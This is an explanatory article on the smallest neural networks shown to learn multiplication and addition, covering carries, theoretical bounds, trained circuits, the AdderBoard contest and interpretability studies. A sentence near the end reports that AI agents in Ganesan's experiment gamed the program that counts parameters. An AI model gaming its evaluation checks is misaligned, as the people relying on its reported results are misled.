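# The smallest neural networks that learn multi-digit multiplication, and the algorithms they learn

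## What long multiplication asks of a neural network

Long multiplication is the schoolbook method of multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, lining up the results by place value, and adding them with carries. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. Multiplication is a good test for neural networks because a computer can generate unlimited problems and check every answer exactly. Researchers have given networks different tasks under the name of multiplication, so the results can look contradictory. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on products of two four-digit numbers, and it got 1% of them right in the plainest input format. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with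 an Application to Integer Multiplication*, gave a different task to a network with 321 parameters, which made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

### Columns and carries

Number the digits of each operand from the units, starting at 0, so that 8331 has $a_0=1$, $a_1=3$, $a_2=3$ and $a_3=8$. A partial product is the product $a_i b_j$ of one digit from each operand. It counts for $10^{i+j}$ in the answer, so all partial products with the same $i+j$ belong in one column, and their total is the column sum:

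$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Column sums often exceed 9. Each column therefore keeps one digit and passes the rest to the next column as a carry, $r_k$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, fold the column sum and the incoming carry into a single quantity, the running sum $\hat c_k$, which fixes both the output digit $c_k$ and the next carry:

$$\hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad r_{-1}=0$$

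"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, and the brackets mean "drop the fraction". A running sum of 49 gives the digit 9 and a carry of 4.

Take 8331 × 5015, the example with which Bai and colleagues illustrate their data format:

| Column k | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3·5 + 1·1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
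| 2 | 3·5 + 3·1 + 1·0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8·5 + 3·1 + 3·0 + 1·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8·1 + 3·0 + 3·5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8·0 + 3·5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the digits give 41779965.

The middle columns of the table add the most partial products. Column 3 adds four, its neighbours add three each, and the columns at the edges add one or none. Because of carries, a digit also depends on every column to its right, so $c_3$ depends on ten of the sixteen partial products and $c_7$ on all sixteen. Changing the units digit of one factor can change every digit of the answer, as in 3333 × 3 = 9999 and 3334 × 3 = 10002.

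The top digits are still easier than the middle ones, since the rough size of the product usually determines them. For example, 8331 × 5015 is a little over 8000 × 5000, so it starts with a 4. This kind of estimate doesn't help with $c_3$ or $c_4$. The same pattern appears in an early experiment, *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations* (2015), in which a network took in pictures of two four-digit numbers and drew a picture of their product. It got the units digit and the top two digits right but drew the central four as a blur.

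Carries are also larger in multiplication than in addition. When two numbers are added, the carry is 0 or 1. In 9999 × 9999, column 3 produces a carry of 35, and for two numbers made of n nines the corresponding carry is 9n − 1, so it grows with the length of the numbers. People avoid these large carries by working in rows. They multiply 8331 by 5, write the result down, multiply 8331 by the next digit, and add the rows at the end. Within a row the carry never exceeds 8. This method requires somewhere to write the rows, which a network doesn't have unless somebody supplies it.

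### The parts of a network

A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer that turns 8 numbers into 16 has 8 × 16 weights and normally 16 added constants, for a total of 144 parameters. A feedforward network runs its layers in order, without loops, so it does the same amount of computation on every input.

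In principle, a network with one layer between input and output can multiply numbers of a fixed length. Such a network can represent any function from discrete inputs to discrete outputs if it is wide enough, though the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that the necessary width may be prohibitive. A lookup table for multiplying two four-digit numbers would need 100 million entries. Small networks are interesting because they have no room for such a table.

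Two operations in schoolbook multiplication are hard to compute with weighted sums. The first is multiplying two digits. Their product is not a weighted sum of them, so the network has to build the times table using its nonlinear activation functions. The second is taking the remainder after division by ten, which drops from 9 to 0 when the running sum goes from 49 to 50. If the network's internal estimate of the sum is off by one, the answer is still about the right size, but the digit is wrong.

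A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step with the same parameters. It can therefore run for more steps without needing more parameters. The state is well suited to storing a carry.

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes them roughly as follows. The input is a sequence of tokens, in arithmetic usually one per digit or sign. Each token becomes a list of numbers at its own position, and a stack of blocks then revises that list. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, which both add their output to the list. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

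Each head in an attention layer scores the current position against itself and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix information from these positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. To get $c_2$ right, the network needs some combination of heads to bring together the digits for $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$.

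A transformer of this kind writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, divides addition into three tasks: attention lines up the digits, the feedforward layers do the arithmetic, and writing token by token passes the carry from one digit to the next. Multiplication involves the same three tasks, but with many more digit pairs to line up.

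Training usually means gradient descent. The parameters start at random values, the network produces answers to a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong they are. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly that way. After thousands of repetitions, the loss is low or has stopped falling. Gradient descent follows only the local slope, so it can stall even when a perfect setting of the same parameters exists. A network that can represent multiplication therefore won't necessarily learn it through training, though people often confuse the two.

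### Order, base and written steps

Bai and colleagues write numbers units first, so 8331 becomes 1338 and the product, 41779965, becomes 56997714. The first digit their network writes then depends on a single partial product. Satariyan and colleagues write the highest digit first, as usual, so their network's first digit depends on a chain of carries from columns it has not yet written. The written digits leave out the carries, which limits how much writing units first helps. In the worked example, columns 2 and 3 both have the digit 9, but column 2 carries 1 and column 3 carries 4.

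The choice of base matters at least as much, so size records for binary and decimal multiplication are not directly comparable. In base 2 the times table has four entries instead of a hundred, and a partial product is 1 only when both digits are 1, but the numbers are about 3.3 times longer. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks to copy the steps of the schoolbook method, using 100 recorded calculations for binary multiplication and 10,000 for decimal. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), which reports earlier work on the same approach, the binary multiplier has 5,280 parameters and the decimal one 162,108. Decimal was also harder for the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that repeatedly applies one local update to a grid. An improved version in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017)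 failed at decimal multiplication until its designers encoded each decimal digit as four binary digits.

A network can answer directly, writing only the product, or it can first write intermediate steps in a scratchpad, also called chain of thought. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a language model to write out every step. For 5847 × 2, the model starts with a carry of 0, takes the 7, computes 7 × 2 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. It then takes the 4, computes 4 × 2 = 8, adds the carry to get 9, and so on until it reaches 11694. Each step requires only one-digit arithmetic facts and the text already written.

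Writing out the steps has a large effect on training. Satariyan and colleagues report that their transformer reached 100% accuracy with written steps after 13,000 training steps, while their best direct-answer run ended at 89% after 100,000. Bai and colleagues began training a two-layer transformer with the steps written out, then deleted them a few tokens at a time until only the direct answer remained.

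### What counts as a right answer

The measure that matters for arithmetic is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit is right. Digit accuracy, the share of single digits that are right, can make a network look much better than it is. When Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer on direct answers from the start, its digit accuracy settled at about 81% and its exact-match accuracy at about 1%. With eight digits in an answer, 81% means an average of about one and a half wrong digits per product, and nearly every product had at least one.

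Both figures normally refer to new problems of the same lengths as those in training. High accuracy on these problems rules out plain memorising. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained on 80,800 examples, only about one in a thousand of the possible four-digit pairs. But a network can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly and still lack length generalisation, the ability to multiply numbers longer than any in training.

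The choice of test numbers also matters, because a network that handles carries poorly can still do well on random numbers. Satariyan and colleagues found that problems with many carries were rare under uniform sampling, so they added more of them to the training data. Papazov and colleagues test long operands on random pairs and also on numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 777…7 × 333…3. They include the repeated digits because of the Neural GPU, which handled random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples but failed in later tests on long carries and symmetrical inputs.

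### Four questions for any "smallest" network

Which network counts as the smallest that multiplies depends on which parameters are counted. Papailiopoulos counts a number once however many places the network uses it, and counts position codes only if training sets them. *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest, run by the investment firm Paradigm, that also counts frozen weights and most other stored constants. The same network can therefore have different sizes under the two sets of rules. *TinyAdder*, an adder whose designer set all the weights by hand, has a count of 36 that leaves out direct copies of a value. Weights set by hand can show what an architecture can represent, but they are not evidence that training would find them.

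The difficulty also depends on how much of the multiplication is already done in the input. Wei's network receives a grid that already holds every partial product, so it only has to shift, add and carry. That is arguably the hard part, but a transformer that receives two strings of digits must also find the pairs and multiply them. Much smaller changes to the input can also have a large effect. Putting a space between neighbouring digits took the transformer of Satariyan and colleagues from 1% to 89% exact match, though the 89% is the best of three runs and the 1% comes from a single run.

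Training data differ in how much of the multiplication procedure they spell out. Some networks get only problems and answers, and have to find a method themselves. Ben Slama and Armetta supply every written step. Papazov and colleagues supply a record of what a hand-built calculator reads, writes and does next on a grid, but hide its internal state. Wei supplies the correct next grid for each step. All three approaches need a working multiplication program to make the training data, so a success shows that gradient descent can recover a known procedure from a record of its steps. Finding a procedure from answers alone is a different task, and networks have done it much less often so far.

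Long multiplication repeats a few operations many times, so either the network or the program running it must control the repetition and determine when to stop. In Wei's case, an ordinary program applies the learned rule until the grid no longer changes. The networks of Papazov and colleagues output every move, including the one that ends the calculation. A transformer runs inside a loop that feeds its output back to it. Papailiopoulos has a sensible test for this loop, which is that it should work unchanged for a different task when given different weights. If the loop pairs up the digits or passes the carry along, the program is doing part of the arithmetic, and the parameter count covers only the rest.

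## How small a multiplying network can be in principle

Training may not find the smallest network that can multiply, and a computer may not be able to run that network accurately. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) separate three properties of a network: which functions it can express, how many units and parameters it needs to express them, and how quickly training finds good parameters. (A unit is one weighted sum in a layer and the nonlinear function applied to it, called the activation function.) Numerical precision also matters, because a mathematically correct construction can fail on a computer that keeps only seven decimal digits.

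### Two units, or four

If the inputs are two numbers u and v, rather than strings of digits, multiplication reduces to squaring. The square of u + v contains the term 2uv and the square of u − v contains −2uv, while everything else in them is the same. Subtracting one from the other leaves 4uv:

$$uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}$$

A network whose activation function is x² therefore needs only two hidden units, one to square the sum of the inputs and one to square their difference. It has six weights and multiplies any two real numbers exactly. For 8331 × 5015, the units compute 13346² = 178,115,716 and 3316² = 10,995,856, and a quarter of the difference between these squares is 41,779,965.

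This network can also take digits as input, since 8331 is a weighted sum of 8, 3, 3 and 1. With eight input digits, two squaring units and one output, it has 18 weights and gives the exact product of any two four-digit numbers. But the output is a single number, and splitting it into eight digits is the hard part, which the 18 weights don't do. Software does this invisibly whenever it prints a number, whereas a network would have to compute remainders. This is hard because the units digit climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back ten million times as the product runs from 0 to 100 million.

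Ordinary networks don't use squaring as their activation function. Lin and colleagues show that four units with almost any smooth activation function σ can imitate it. Near zero, such a function is approximately a constant plus a linear term plus a quadratic term, $\sigma_0 + \sigma_1 x + \sigma_2 x^2/2$. Adding σ(x) and σ(−x) cancels the linear term and leaves $2\sigma_0 + \sigma_2 x^2$, plus much smaller terms in x⁴ and beyond. Write S(x) for the sum σ(x) + σ(−x). Subtracting S(u − v) from S(u + v) removes the constant too, and leaves roughly 4σ₂uv:

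$$uv \approx \frac{S(u+v) - S(u-v)}{4\sigma_2}$$

Each S takes two units, and the relative error shrinks in proportion to u² + v². To multiply large numbers, the network first scales each one down by a small factor λ and then divides the result by λ². If σ₂ is zero at the origin, as it is for the logistic function, adding a constant inside each unit moves the calculation to a point where σ₂ is not zero.

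Lin and colleagues also prove that four hidden units are the minimum for one hidden layer when the activation function has constant, linear and quadratic terms. Two units are enough for x² because it has no constant or linear term to cancel. A variant in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses three approximate squares, with uv = ½[(u+v)² − u² − v²], but a separate small network computes each square.

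The four-unit multiplier approximates products well but is very poor at getting every digit of a long multiplication right. With the exponential function as σ, its relative error is about (u² + v²)/6. When 8331 and 5015 are scaled down to 0.08331 and 0.05015, the network's answer is about 41,846,000 instead of 41,779,965. The error is only 0.16%, but just the first two digits are correct.

A smaller λ reduces this error but increases rounding error. To keep the first error below one half for every pair of four-digit numbers, λ has to be about one eighty-millionth, and the output weights then exceed 10¹⁵. All four units have values very close to 1, and the network computes the product from differences between them of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is about the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so rounding can erase the product. Even 64-bit numbers are barely precise enough. Training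 is another obstacle because, as Lin and colleagues point out, gradient descent can't reach arbitrarily large weights in practice.

Multiplying single digits requires far less precision. A partial product is at most 81, so rounding gives the exact value if the relative error is no more than 0.6%. With the exponential function, this takes output weights of only about 1,100. Sixteen such multipliers, with 64 units in all, would compute every partial product of two four-digit numbers. Working digit by digit is appealing largely because the network can round each small result before errors build up, but it then has to handle columns and carries.

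### Bits, columns and depth

In binary, partial products are easy to compute, and nearly all the difficulty of multiplication is in adding them. Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, build on the fact that a single ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, can multiply two bits. For example, xy = max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both bits are 1. A four-digit decimal number takes up to 14 bits, so a pair of them has up to 196 partial products, each computed by one unit.

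Complexity theorists have studied this problem with threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. For a column of m bits, one layer of m gates can test whether the column sum is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to m. The first output minus the second, plus the third, and so on, equals the sum's lowest binary digit, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. A taller column therefore needs more gates but not more layers.

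Carries between columns are harder to handle, but still need only a fixed number of layers. Hofmeister and colleagues built multiplication circuits with four layers, and Siu and Roychowdhury later reduced this to three. In both cases, the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the numbers. Hajnal and colleagues proved that a two-layer circuit would need exponentially many gates if its weights could grow at most polynomially.

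This limit comes from the middle column of the product. Suppose two numbers are made from arbitrary strings of bits x and y, with one string reversed and enough zeros inserted between the bits of both to keep carries from spilling into the next block. The middle column of their product then adds up $x_0y_0 + x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots$, and the lowest bit of that sum is 1 exactly when the sum is odd. A circuit that multiplies can therefore also decide whether two strings share an odd number of 1s in matching places. Hajnal and colleagues showed that this task is too hard for two layers with small weights.

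So a fixed depth does not rule out multiplying numbers of any length, as long as the network can get wider. Transformer constructions also exist, including a two-layer one that multiplies an N-digit number by a two-digit number.

For ReLU networks, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, give a general recipe that turns a circuit into a network gate by gate. Their adder for two B-bit numbers a and b repeats one step:

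$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad b \leftarrow \text{shift left}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\bigr)$$

Both updates use the old values of a and b and work on each bit separately. The first adds the bits without carrying, and the second puts each carry one place to the left. For 1 + 7 in four bits, the pair 0001 and 0111 becomes 0110 and 0010, then 0100 and 0100, then 0000 and 1000, and finally 1000 and 0000, which is 8. A carry moves one place per step, so the adder needs up to B layers, each 2B units wide.

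Their multiplier shifts and adds, much as people do on paper. It sums as many as B shifted copies of one number, one after another, and keeps only the lowest B bits of the result. This takes up to B² layers, and the network's width is also on the order of B². The full product of two four-digit numbers needs B = 27, or up to 729 layers. This upper bound comes from a general-purpose construction and is a poor guide to the minimum, since threshold circuits can multiply in three layers.

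The adder in this recipe repeats one small step, and a feedforward network needs parameters for a separate copy of that step at each repetition. A network that runs in a loop can store the step once, so its parameter count doesn't depend on the length of the numbers. This is how Wei's 321 parameters can be enough for 4,096 binary digits.

### A circuit learned from the 2-bit times table

At the smallest scale, we can compare what training finds with the true minimum. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) trained networks on the complete multiplication table for 2-bit numbers, which has sixteen entries from 0 × 0 to 3 × 3. The network takes four input bits and must output the four bits of the product. It has three layers of four units, and each unit takes four inputs and a constant, so there are 60 weights in total.

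Every unit outputs +1 or −1, for true or false, according to the sign of its weighted sum. Elser and Lal also require the sum to stay clear of zero by a margin. For a unit with m inputs, they fix the sum of the squared weights at m and set the margin at √(m/3). If n weights are equal and the rest are zero, each of the n weights is √(m/n), and a majority of one vote gives a sum of the same size. Meeting the margin therefore requires n to be at most 3, and n cannot be 2 because two equally weighted inputs can cancel. So a unit that sees all the relevant input patterns in training must either copy one input or take a majority vote of three, with or without negation. When one of the three is the constant, the vote becomes AND or OR.

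Gradient descent can't train such units directly, because a function that jumps from −1 to +1 has no useful slope. Elser and Lal instead treat training as a search for a point that satisfies two sets of constraints. They give every unit its own copy of its inputs, output and weights for every training example. Constraint A requires each unit to be right on its own terms: the output must match the sign of the weighted sum, with the required margin. Constraint B requires the copies to agree, so that a unit's output equals what the next layer receives and the weights are the same for all examples. Each constraint is easy to satisfy separately. If z stands for all these values, and P_A(z) and P_B(z) for the nearest points that satisfy A and B, the method repeats

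$$z \leftarrow z + \beta\,\bigl[P_B\bigl(2P_A(z)-z\bigr) - P_A(z)\bigr]$$

with β = 0.2. The bracket measures the disagreement between the two constraints. When it reaches zero, the network reproduces the whole table.

The method succeeded on the 2-bit table, and the trained network can be read as a circuit. Eight of its twelve units act as AND gates, one acts as an OR gate, and the other three copy a value. When Elser and Lal made either hidden layer narrower, the search no longer found a solution. After allowing votes among five inputs instead of three, they found a network with fewer but more complicated units. It has a single hidden layer of five units and, by the same count, 49 weights.

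An exhaustive search then established the minimum. Using AND and OR gates with two inputs and optional negation, no circuit with seven or fewer gates can produce all four output bits, and eight gates are enough. One of the eight-gate circuits is

$$p_0=a_0b_0,\quad p_3=p_0\wedge a_1b_1,\quad p_2=a_1b_1\wedge\neg p_0,\quad p_1=(a_1b_0\vee a_0b_1)\wedge\neg p_3$$

where ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR and ¬ is NOT. Four gates compute the partial products and four combine them. This is schoolbook multiplication with a shortcut. Column 1 passes on a carry only if all four input bits are 1, which happens only for 3 × 3 = 9, and that is also the only product with a top bit of 1. One gate therefore serves as both the carry and the top digit. The trained network came within one gate of the minimum, though nothing in its training rewarded a low gate count.

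The shortcut is specific to 2-bit numbers, and Elser and Lal see no reason to expect circuits learned at one length to work at another. For the 3-bit table, which has 64 entries up to 7 × 7 = 49, they needed three hidden layers of twelve units each, or 474 weights by the same count, and about 500,000 iterations. With two hidden layers, the search settled into a steady state without finding a solution, which suggests but doesn't prove that none exists. Both experiments trained on every possible problem, so they test whether the method can find a circuit for a known table but can't test generalisation to new problems.

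### From existence to training

People worked out the weights for the squaring units, threshold circuits and ReLU constructions, as they did for hand-set adders such as *TinyAdder*. Kratsios and colleagues say they study what networks could do with unlimited perfect data and idealised training. They also prove that a ReLU network can represent any function on finite-precision numbers exactly, in effect as a lookup table. Since every such function has a network, the existence of one for multiplication is weak evidence that training will find it.

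Many different networks can usually fit the same training examples. Elser and Lal tested gradient descent on random logic circuits with 32 input bits and five layers, though not on the multiplication tables. With 256 examples, a standard ReLU network typically got every output bit right in training but only about 74% right on new inputs, so it had fit the examples without finding the circuit. Their own method came close to perfect accuracy on new inputs, but it searches only among networks built from simple gates, which gives it strong prior information about the form of the solution.

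Gradient descent can miss a good solution even when one is certain to exist. Elser and Lal also tested networks on Rule 30, which computes each new bit in a row from the old bit and its two neighbours. A ReLU network can do this with at most two nonzero weights per unit. They trained one with gradient descent and, after every step, set all but the three largest weights of each unit to zero and rescaled the rest. The correct solution satisfies that restriction, yet the network never got more than about 66% of the training bits right. When they only penalised extra weights, which let the network use more of them during training, it learned the rule perfectly from 160 examples. The contrast is large, though each figure comes from a single run.

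Existence proofs are more useful for diagnosing failures. If a network of some size can multiply and a trained one of the same size doesn't, the cause isn't a shortage of parameters. For example, putting spaces between the digits made the transformer of Satariyan and colleagues far more accurate with essentially the same number of parameters, so having too few parameters can't explain its failure in the plain format.

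## The smallest networks that learn addition

Long multiplication ends with adding columns, and people have searched much harder for the smallest network that adds than for the smallest that multiplies. Most of that search took place in AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos started in February 2026. An entry must be a transformer that writes the sum of two ten-digit numbers one digit at a time and gets at least 99% of 10,000 random test problems right. Entrants may choose the input format, including the order of the digits, as long as the format is fixed and doesn't encode the answer. The contest lists networks with weights learned from data by a general-purpose method separately from networks with weights set by hand.

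### From 6,080 parameters to 57

The contest grew out of a trial in which Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same prompt to train the smallest transformer that could do the task. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644 that got 99.04% of the problems right. The Codex model received digits in pairs, one token per pair, so the input format already lined up the digits, which attention normally has to do.

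Later entrants mostly shrank the network by putting tighter constraints on its weights. The entries from 512 parameters down to 311 replace weight matrices with products of thinner ones. A 7 × 14 matrix has 98 numbers, but a 7 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 14 matrix have only 63 between them. Below 311 parameters, the main trick is tying, which means using the same numbers in several places. On 16 April 2026, tbukic's 62-parameter network was first on the trained list and evindor's 67-parameter network was second.

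Evindor is the user name of Arseniy Zarechnev, whose *MicroAdder* (2026) describes a smaller network that isn't on the April list. It has 57 parameters, and no trained entry on that list is smaller. It correctly solved all 10,010 problems in the contest's test program, which consist of 10,000 random problems and ten edge cases. The weights and test program are public, so the accuracy is easy to check. The explanations need more caution, because on the project's code page Zarechnev calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper.

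### Inside the 57-parameter network

The network has one layer with one attention head. It reads both addends starting from the units digit and writes the sum in the same order. At each position it keeps five numbers, two for the digit and three for the place value.

| Part | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| Codes for the ten digits | 3 |
| Place code for the eleventh digit of the answer | 3 |
| Place code for the equals sign | 3 |
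| Attention scores: projection | 12 |
| Attention scores: rotation | 1 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| First half of the feedforward layer | 10 |
| One matrix shared by attention, feedforward layer and output | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 |
| Total | 57 |

The digits line up because matching digits have the same place code. The units digits of both operands and of the answer share one code, the tens digits share another, and so on. For place i the code is

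$$\left(3.5\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{10},\; 3.5\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{10},\; 0.15\,i\right)$$

which puts the ten places evenly around a circle and adds a slow ramp. These codes are fixed, so they cost no parameters. The head scores tokens by place alone, and the two digits of a column therefore get the same score whatever their values are.

The network predicts digit i from the position of digit i − 1, so the attention head must attend one place ahead. Using a single projection for both queries and keys would by itself make the attention scores symmetrical, so that place 3 attended to place 4 exactly as strongly as place 4 to place 3. The network breaks this symmetry by rotating one relative to the other by a learned angle, which is 28° in the trained network. It then compresses the head's output to a single number before combining it with the other information.

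Zarechnev attributes the carry to the feedforward layer, whose two hidden units act as thresholds. With only one hidden unit, the network got about 60% of tokens right. But *MicroAdder* gives two different accounts of how the thresholds get their information. Its introduction says the network looks ahead at the input digits because it can't chain carries through digits it hasn't written yet. That argument doesn't work when the answer is written from the ones digit up, because the network has already written every digit to the right. The paper later says that the 57-parameter version does pass carries along through its written answer.

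The second method could work as follows. Let x and y be the input digits in the previous column, and z the answer digit that the network wrote there. If that column produced no carry, x + y − z is 0 or −1. For example, if x and y are 3 and 4, z is 7 or 8. If the column produced a carry, the difference is 10 or 9. For example, if x and y are 7 and 5, z is 2 or 3. A single threshold can separate the two cases, however long the chain of carries, because z already reflects the carry that came in from the right. The failure with a single hidden unit fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is correct.

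Decoding reuses the digit codes. The ten codes lie 7.7° apart on an arc of a circle, and three numbers describe them all: the arc's radius, its starting angle and the step between digits. The network projects its five numbers onto a point in the same plane and picks the digit whose code has the largest dot product with that point. All ten codes have the same length, so this is the digit closest in direction. For most digits, the point has to be within about 3.9° of the code's angle to be decoded correctly. The arc covers less than a fifth of the circle, which puts 9 far from 0, so the feedforward layer has to produce the drop from 9 to 0 when a column overflows.

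This design does not extend to longer numbers. An eleventh place would land on the same point of the circle as the units and differ only on the ramp. In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026), a Hacker News discussion started by the user ks2048, readers asked what such networks do with 11 digits. On 28 February, one reader tested the 311-parameter entry on a single problem, 12345678900 + 1. It output 96913456789, in which even the first digit is wrong.

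### Getting it to train

Zarechnev describes a long plateau in training followed by a sudden jump in accuracy, a pattern researchers call grokking. At first the network gets 50–70% of tokens right but almost no whole sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, the share of correct sums rises from near zero to above 90%. The 57-parameter network made this jump at about step 44,000 of 60,000, in a run that took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Most runs of an earlier 75-parameter version never made the jump.

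Long carry chains are the main difficulty. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so each extra column makes a chain ten times rarer in random problems. Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy problems in early training from 30% to 80%. He also faded them out on a fixed schedule, between steps 15,000 and 45,000 for the smallest networks. Previously, the training program removed them once the network got more than 90% of tokens right. Accuracy then fell and the program brought them back, in a cycle that never settled.

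He reports that this raised the success rate from about 10% of random starting points to 100%, based on three runs with 74 parameters. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of three successes in a row would be 0.1%, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The new rate could still be well below 100%, since a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. For the networks with 67 and 57 parameters, Zarechnev lists only one successful seed each. He also changed the share of carries and the schedule together, so his comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

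He couldn't reliably tell which weights he could remove by inspecting them after training. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the whole network cut accuracy to 61.5% in a version with six numbers per position, but worked in a version with five. In another version, two trained matrices were very different (a cosine similarity of −0.30), but when he made them identical and trained the network again, it learned another solution that was just as accurate.

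### Weights set by hand

In April 2026, an entry by lokimorty brought the smallest network on the hand-set list down to 10 parameters. The 36-parameter version of *TinyAdder* ranks lower, but its designer explains it in detail in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. Its method is completely different from the one in *MicroAdder* and never computes a carry.

The first layer computes the place value of every digit. Some attention heads lower each score by a penalty proportional to distance, and attention then exponentiates the scores to get weights. If the penalty grows by ln 10 per position, each step away from the marker at the start of a number makes the weight ten times smaller, which produces the powers of ten. The second layer averages over the whole sequence, counting the digits of both operands as positive and the answer digits already written as negative. When rescaled,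 this average equals the part of the sum that the network still has to write.

The output step then picks the digit d for which d + 0.5 is closest to this remainder, measured in units of the current place. For example, 7650676663 + 0149460439 = 07800137102. After the leading zero, the remainder is 7.80 billion. Since 7.80 is closer to 7.5 than to 6.5 or 8.5, the network writes 7 and has about 0.80 billion left.

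This requires the whole sum to fit in one number with at least 11 digits of precision, so *TinyAdder* uses 64-bit numbers. Its designer doubts that a transformer could learn the method in practice, because the very large output scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers.

The size of this design depends on what is counted. It has 95 nonzero weights, or 36 without those that only copy a value. With some changes to the design, and without counting the input codes, the designer gets to about 12. A separate version of *TinyAdder* has a count of 9. That count includes shared numbers only once, as the contest does, and leaves out lists of consecutive whole numbers, such as 0 to 9, because a command called `arange` generates them. The file describes this as "pushing the rules".

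Moving a number from the weights into the code can lower the parameter count without making the network any simpler. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* acknowledges that free use of arange and counting only unique values can make the total almost arbitrarily small, and that the slope of the distance penalty should arguably count. *MicroAdder*'s count of 57 is lenient in the same way, though to a lesser degree, because it leaves out ten values that Zarechnev froze before training. Under Paradigm's stricter rules, the total could be 67.

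Zarechnev compares his trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 of some hand-set adders, and treats the ratio of 1.43 as a measure of how many more parameters a network needs when it has to learn the solution. I would not read much into that ratio, because it depends on which adder is chosen for comparison. The trained network is nearly six times as large as the 10-parameter entry but smaller than *TinyAdder*, counted at 95 weights.

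By October 2026 the records were lower still. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent designed from the contest's rules in eight minutes for $1.05. It has one layer with two heads and passed the contest's test program with three random seeds. Ganesan mentions no training, so the adder belongs with the hand-set entries and doesn't beat the 57-parameter network, which was trained. He gives the previous best as 6 parameters, marked "disputed", or 10 under strict counting. In the next session, the agents gamed the program that counts the parameters.

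### Adders that see only three columns

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first, so a digit can depend on carries from columns it hasn't written yet. They found that the model computes each digit in a single step, just before writing it, and that the heads' attention moves across the columns from left to right.

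For the thousands digit of the answer, each head handles one column:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries, which gives ten possible results.
- Another looks at the hundreds and distinguishes three cases: the digits produce a carry, they add up to exactly 9 and would pass one on, or neither.
- The last looks at the tens and determines only whether they produce a carry.

Together these give 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the feedforward layer has memorised the right digit for each. They didn't test this last step, but they have better evidence for the heads. When they replaced the output of the head that adds the digits with its average, the loss on problems without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

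Their account also predicted that the network would fail on sums like 445 + 555. The carry starts in the units and passes through two columns that each add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on a column that none of the heads attends to. The network was unreliable on such sums, though it could do 45 + 55. This result supports the account more strongly than a tidy attention pattern does, partly because Quirke and Barez chose three heads to make the network easiest to interpret. Two heads also work, but each then seems to do several jobs, and with four heads, two of them overlap. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also reports separate heads for adding digits and using carries, in a network whose number of heads was chosen in the same way.

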